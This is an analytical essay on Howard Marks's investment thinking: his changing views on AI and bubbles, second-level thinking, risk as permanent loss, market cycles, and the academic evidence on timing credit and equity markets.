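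In a podcast that July, Marks gave unpredictability as another reason for his higher estimate, according to 龙's *霍华德·马克斯：AI改变了我的判断*. That is a weaker reason than autonomy, because unpredictability widens the range of possible outcomes at both ends without necessarily raising the average. One of the hosts suggested that Marks had been a little bewitched by AI, and he replied that it depended on what one meant by emotional.

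Marks's investment advice hardly changed. The February memo repeats, word for word, December's conclusion that nobody should go all in, because that risks ruin, or stay out altogether, because that risks missing a great advance. Marks also noticed that Claude's case against a bubble covered the technology and the demand for it but not the prices of AI assets. 华尔街见闻's *霍华德马克斯：我对AI的看法彻底变了* therefore wrongly claims that he had completely dropped his worries about a bubble. In June he still considered buying AI shares "closer to speculating" than to analysis, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported.

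By October Marks thought the market was not yet in a full bubble. 黃 (2026), in *AI類股接連下挫、華爾街頻喊泡沫 投資大師馬克斯不認同*, reports his view that investors lose their fear of risk in a true bubble, whereas Wall Street was constantly talking about an AI bubble. This is a poor test, because people also warned of a bubble in the late 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, and Marks got the idea for *bubble.com* from a book about bubbles published in 1999. The valuations in the same article are better evidence, though they are mixed. The five largest technology companies traded at about 23 times forecast earnings, compared with 65 times in 2000, but the whole market traded at 41 times its average earnings over ten years, close to its 1999 high of 44.

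Marks has been more consistently gloomy about AI's effect on jobs. In December he called the outlook for employment "terrifying" and feared that a few billionaires would be blamed for putting millions out of work, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Marks Says AI Terrifying for Jobs, Queries Debt Cost* (2025). He has since proposed a task force on what AI will do to jobs and tax revenue, 华尔街见闻 reported. He also asked whether AI, if it replaces workers, can replace them as taxpayers too.

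The newest memo, *A Layman Thinks About AI*, appeared on 11 November 2026 and works through eleven questions, among them who will profit and what AI means for the credit markets. Marks says he cannot answer them definitively. He says he knows nothing about how AI does what it does, and quotes Claude's explanation that developers know how they train a model but can explain only small parts of what happens inside it. Claude compared this to having a complete record of every trade in a market and still not knowing why prices moved.

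His main argument is about how many things an investor has to get right. Someone who judges the economy, an industry, a company and the market, with a 60% chance of being right about each, will be right about all four only 13% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

Marks then lists six things an AI investor must judge: the technology, the demand for computing power, the competition, who benefits, the supply of finance, and the timing. If the investor has a 60% chance of being right on each, and the judgements are independent, the chance of being right on all six is less than 5%.

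Marks notes that the 13% assumes the four judgements are independent. They rarely are, because several of them usually rest on the same view of AI. Suppose an investor's general view of AI is right half the time, and each judgement has an 80% chance of being correct when that view is right and a 40% chance when it is wrong. Each judgement is still right 60% of the time overall, but the chance of getting all four right rises to (0.8⁴ + 0.4⁴) ÷ 2, or about 22%. If the four were always all right or all wrong together, it would be 60%. The chance can also fall below 13%. For example, an investor who correctly predicts huge demand for AI may be wrong about profits because that demand attracts competitors.

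Marks has argued throughout his career that an investor who pays a low enough price can misjudge the economy and still profit. It is also possible to lose money despite being right about everything, if the price already reflected expectations of even better news.

Marks writes that AI is too important for investors to avoid, and that each of them must decide how much to risk and in what form. This is reasonable advice, but it will be hard to judge, because a moderate position in AI will look sensible whether the shares double or halve. By contrast, in January 2000 he told readers that a particular group of shares looked far too expensive, and within three years they could see whether he was right.

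## What do the two books teach, and does the evidence support it?

Marks's first book, *The Most Important Thing* (2011), largely reworks his memos. He had noticed that he kept telling clients one idea was "the most important thing", then saying the same of another ten minutes later. In July 2003 he wrote a memo listing eighteen of these ideas, and the book grew from that list. Marks calls the book his creed and warns readers not to expect a manual. It has no valuation formulas and few numbers, and it spends more time on limiting risk than on earning returns. The 2013 annotated edition added admiring comments from the investors Seth Klarman and Joel Greenblatt, among others, and from Paul Johnson, who taught from the book at Columbia. Because they contributed to the edition, they were not independent reviewers.

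### Second-level thinking

Second-level thinking is Marks's term for asking how your view differs from the one already reflected in the price, and why yours is better. A first-level thinker sees a good company and buys its shares, while a second-level thinker also asks how good other investors already think it is.

Suppose a company earns $2 a share, its profits are growing by 20% a year, and its shares cost $100, or 50 times earnings. After five more years it earns about $5 a share. If investors by then see it as a more ordinary business and pay 20 times earnings, the shares still cost about $100. The buyer was right about the company's growth but gained nothing except any dividends. If profits grow by 15% a year instead, the shares end up at about $80. Few large companies sustain even that rate. Marks (2001), in *You Can't Predict. You Can Prepare*, cites a Fortune article on 150 large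 companies over three periods of about twenty years, in which only four or five companies per period sustained 15% growth.

The idea works well as a check before buying. An investor who can't say what everyone else has got wrong has no reason to expect an above-average return. But the idea doesn't tell him how to find the mistake. Marks thinks the consensus is usually as close to the truth as most people can get, so most people who disagree with it will be wrong.

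### Risk as permanent loss

Finance theory usually measures risk by volatility, or how widely returns vary around their average. Marks defines risk as the chance of losing money permanently. If a price halves and then recovers, only an investor who had to sell at the bottom loses money permanently.

The case for volatility is that anyone can calculate it from past returns and use it to compare managers. Marks (2001), in *What's It All About, Alpha?*, accepts that such comparisons matter. He writes that if one manager earns 8% a year from Treasury bills and another earns 8% from shares in emerging markets, the first almost certainly did the better job. Less obvious cases are hard to judge without a number for risk.

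Marks replies that volatility measures the wrong thing. Swings that a university endowment can ignore may ruin a retiree who lives off the same portfolio, so no single figure describes the portfolio's risk. Past volatility can also miss a rare disaster. Suppose a fund lends to weak companies, earns 8% in each of nine years and loses 60% in the tenth. Its measured volatility is zero for the first nine years, and clients double their money, but after the tenth they have 80 cents for every dollar they put in.

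This reply is convincing for loans, most of which pay on time while a few fail badly. It is less convincing for a broad portfolio of shares, whose ordinary swings give a reasonable idea of how much an investor could lose in a bad year. High volatility also reduces compound growth for long-term investors, as Marks's own first memo implied.

His definition has another drawback, which he admits. Oaktree bought bonds of Conseco, a troubled insurer, in June 2000. A year later, after Oaktree had sold them, Marks still could not say how risky the investment had been. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether Oaktree's returns were high for the risks it took.

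### The answer to the efficient-market hypothesis

Marks accepts about half of the efficient-market hypothesis, which he learned at Chicago. He agrees that prices absorb news quickly, but not that this makes them right. Yahoo's shares sold for $237 in January 2000 and $11 in April 2001, and he argues that at least one of those prices must have been wrong. A strict believer in the hypothesis could answer that both were sensible given what investors knew at the time, but Yahoo's outlook would have had to worsen enormously in fifteen months to justify a 95% fall.

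Knowing that prices are often wrong doesn't help an investor who can't tell which ones. Marks therefore considers the markets for large companies' shares and major government bonds very hard to beat. The economist Burton Malkiel takes a similar view in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, which concludes that stock markets are more efficient and less predictable than many academic critics believe.

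Marks disagrees with the theory about less efficient markets, where information is poor and investors differ more in skill. Prices there can be far too high or far too low. He stresses that not everyone benefits from this, because every bargain requires somebody to sell too cheaply. Skilled investors can win more in these markets, and unskilled ones can lose more.

As evidence, Marks uses figures from David Swensen, who ran Yale's endowment. Over the ten years to 1997, a manager of US shares ranked a quarter of the way down the list by returns earned 2.5 percentage points a year more than one ranked three-quarters of the way down. Among venture capital managers, who back young companies, the gap was 21.2 points. Marks takes the wider gap as a sign that skill matters more in venture capital.

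Luck could also produce a gap. If all share managers were equally skilled, and each one's return differed randomly from the average by about six points in a typical year, they would end up about 2.5 points apart after ten years. For luck to produce the venture capital gap, the random differences would have to be about 50 points a year, which is a lot, but a venture fund can owe most of its profit to one company. A better test would be whether the managers who led in one decade also led in the next, since luck alone would not keep them ahead.

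Even that test would not satisfy a defender of the hypothesis, who could say that the leaders kept winning because they kept taking more risk. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because any test of whether prices are right also tests an assumption about the fair reward for risk. Marks makes the problem worse for himself by believing that some markets offer too much return for their risk while also saying that nobody can put a number on the risk.

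Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for times when investors could have known that a risky asset would probably earn less than a safe one. The risky asset's price must have been too high at those times, because a fair reward for risk is never negative. Marks's theory of cycles implies that such times exist.

### How the cycle is supposed to shift the odds

Marks first set out the theory in his November 2001 memo and expanded it into *Mastering the Market Cycle* (2018). The argument runs as follows:

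1. Nobody forecasts the economy consistently better than others do, and prices already include the consensus forecast.
2. An investor should therefore think of the future as a range of outcomes, some likelier than others. In *Mastering the Market Cycle*, a set of slides for the California pension fund CalPERS, Marks compares investing to drawing one ticket from a bowl of lottery tickets.
3. Markets move in cycles because each stage causes the next. In good times lending looks safe, so lenders compete by accepting lower interest and weaker borrowers. Some of those borrowers default, and frightened lenders then refuse even sound companies. The few who still lend can demand high interest from good borrowers, and their profits draw the others back.
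4. The market's position in the cycle changes the mix of tickets. When investors are confident and money is plentiful, prices are high and more of the tickets are losers.
5. Investors can judge the present position from prices, lending terms and other people's behaviour. They should adjust their risk posture, meaning how aggressive or defensive their portfolio is, without trying to say when the cycle will turn.

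Marks has described risk posture as a scale from 0 to 100, according to 25iq's *Lessons from Howard Marks' New Book* (2018). An investor at 0 is out of the market, and one at 100 is fully invested and using aggressive methods such as borrowing.

In an example with invented odds, risky assets either gain 20% or lose 15% over a year, while cash earns 3%. A steady investor always keeps 60% of his money in risky assets. A second investor keeps 90% there when the market is low in its cycle, 60% in the middle and 30% when it is high.

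| Position in the cycle | Chance of a 20% gain | Chance of a 15% loss | Average return, steady investor | Average return, adjusting investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Middle | 65% | 35% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 45% | 55% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

If the market spends equal time in each position, the steady investor averages 5.5% a year and the adjusting investor 6.7%. The adjusting investor will still often look foolish, because near the top, risky assets have a 45% chance of another good year, in which he would earn 8.1% and the steady investor 13.2%.

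His advantage also depends on reading the cycle correctly. If he mistakes highs for lows or lows for highs 30% of the time, the advantage shrinks from 1.2 points to about 0.5. If he is wrong half the time, it disappears, and trading costs leave him worse off.

### Is this a forecast after all?

Marks says he doesn't forecast, but anyone who raises the chance of a loss from 35% to 55% is forecasting returns. Other investors are trying to do the same, and Marks concedes in the CalPERS slides that prices already reflect their efforts. If a market were obviously too high, those investors should have sold already.

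The best reply is to admit that it is a forecast, but an easier one. A life insurer cannot say which customers will die this year, yet it knows to charge an 80-year-old more than a 30-year-old. Marks also writes, in Oaktree Capital's anniversary selection of memos, that he makes market calls only when he finds the market "crazily elevated or depressed". At such times, forced selling or fear of missing out might explain why other investors have not corrected the price.

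But an insurer calculates its odds from millions of deaths, and Marks's five calls are far too few to show whether his odds were right. Timing also matters more than the theory suggests. In 2001 Marks admitted that he and many others had begun complaining about high share prices years too soon. Some cautious managers lost their jobs or clients while they waited, and others gave up and bought just before the crash.

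### The evidence from credit

Academic studies can draw on many more years of data. In *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) tested whether lenders earn poor returns after lending freely to weak companies. For each year from 1962 to 2008, they estimated how likely American companies were to default, then compared the companies that had borrowed most with those that had borrowed least or were repaying debt.

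When the quality of the heavy borrowers was one standard deviation worse, high-yield bonds returned 4.5 percentage points less, relative to Treasurys, over the next year. Borrower quality explained 12% of the variation in these returns over one year and 29% over three. Most of the variation was unexplained, as one would expect of a measure that shifts the odds but doesn't determine the outcome.

Total corporate borrowing mattered less than which companies were borrowing. Two-year returns were 7.1 points lower after unusually fast debt growth among the riskiest fifth of companies, and 3.5 points lower after such growth among the safest fifth.

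The study also offers a way around the joint-hypothesis problem. High-yield bonds usually do worse than Treasurys in bad times, so investors should demand a higher expected return for owning them. But in 14 of the years, Greenwood and Hanson's model clearly predicted that they would earn less than Treasurys over the next three years, and in 13 of those cases they did.

The 13 successes are less impressive than they sound because the three-year periods overlap and most fall within a few credit booms. Greenwood and Hanson also fitted the model behind this count to the whole period, so investors at the time could not have used it. Still, the result supports Marks better than anything in his record of market calls, because it includes bad forecasts as well as good ones.

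### The evidence from shares

Greenwood and Hanson found that their measure did not predict share returns, and other measures have mostly disappointed too. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, used data up to the end of 2021 to re-examine 29 newer and 17 older variables that researchers had used to predict how much shares would beat safe assets. They tested the variables in-sample, by fitting a rule to the whole history, and out-of-sample, by making each forecast using only earlier data, as a real investor must. More than a third of the newer variables failed even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. A few still worked reasonably well.

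Some of the failed predictors resemble what Marks looks at. In an earlier version of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov report results for an index of investor sentiment, the ratio of earnings to share prices, and the proportion of new corporate financing that comes from selling shares. The last is roughly the stock-market equivalent of Greenwood and Hanson's measure. Out of sample, all three forecast worse than assuming that shares would earn their past average. However, these tests cover forecasts of a year or less, and Marks says that prices can take much longer to correct.

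Valuation has a better record over long periods, at least in hindsight. *Market Timing*, by Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney, examines whether investors could decide how much to hold in shares by comparing prices with ten years of average earnings. Shares have done much better after cheap periods than after expensive ones. But this comparison uses the full history to decide which periods were cheap, a problem that the three acknowledge and that Hoffstein, of the investment firm Newfound Research, also highlights. An investor in 1995 could not know that shares would stay expensive by older standards for most of the next thirty years. Without hindsight, the strategy pointed in the right direction, but its results were "weak and disappointing".

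In *Sin a Little*, a summary from AQR, the investment firm where the three worked, Asness writes that momentum can also help with timing. Momentum is the tendency of recent price trends to continue. An investor who waited for prices to start falling before selling might avoid some of Marks's trouble with being early. Even so, Asness considers it very hard to time one or two markets and recommends only small adjustments.

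Credit is probably easier to judge than shares because a bond's terms limit what its holder can earn. High-yield bonds lose an average of 2.3 points a year to defaults. If they yield only three points more than Treasurys, a rise of about a third in those losses wipes out the advantage. If they yield eight points more, losses could triple and the holder would still come out ahead. Shares have no fixed limit on their returns, and an expensive company may grow for longer than anyone expected. Marks's theory is therefore strongest in credit, the market where he made his career.

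### What reviewers made of the cycle book

Laurence Siegel, of the CFA Institute Research Foundation, thought Marks had one great and correct idea and repeated it too often. In Advisor Perspectives' *On Pig Farming, Cobwebs and Howard Marks* (2018), he also questioned whether cycles need emotional investors. When pork is expensive, farmers raise more pigs. The pigs take a long time to grow, and by the time they are sold, so many farmers have done the same that the price collapses. This can happen even when every farmer acts rationally, because none of them knows how much the others will produce. Lenders face a similar delay, since losses on today's loans appear only years later.

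Greenwood and Hanson found that borrowers' credit quality tended to fall after years of few defaults and high returns. This fits Marks's view that lenders expect good times to last, though Greenwood and Hanson could not settle the cause either. A lack of information among lenders is a less natural explanation, because they could see that their borrowers were getting weaker.

CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2019) also found the book repetitive, and criticised it for leaving out commodity and political cycles and any analysis of the market at the time. Malkiel called it too long but wise in *'Mastering the Market Cycle' Review* (2018), which the blog John Brown's Notes and Essays reposted from the Wall Street Journal. He worried that it would tempt readers who lack Marks's skill into timing the market, although he noted that Marks devotes a chapter to how hard that is.

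Malkiel suggested that ordinary investors rebalance instead. Suppose an investor starts with $60 in shares and $40 in bonds, and the shares rise by half while the bonds stay flat. Shares now make up 69% of the portfolio, so the investor sells $12 of them to get back to 60%. Marks might go well below 60% if he thought the market was near a peak. The rebalancer also sells after a rise and buys after a fall, but doesn't have to decide where the market is in its cycle.
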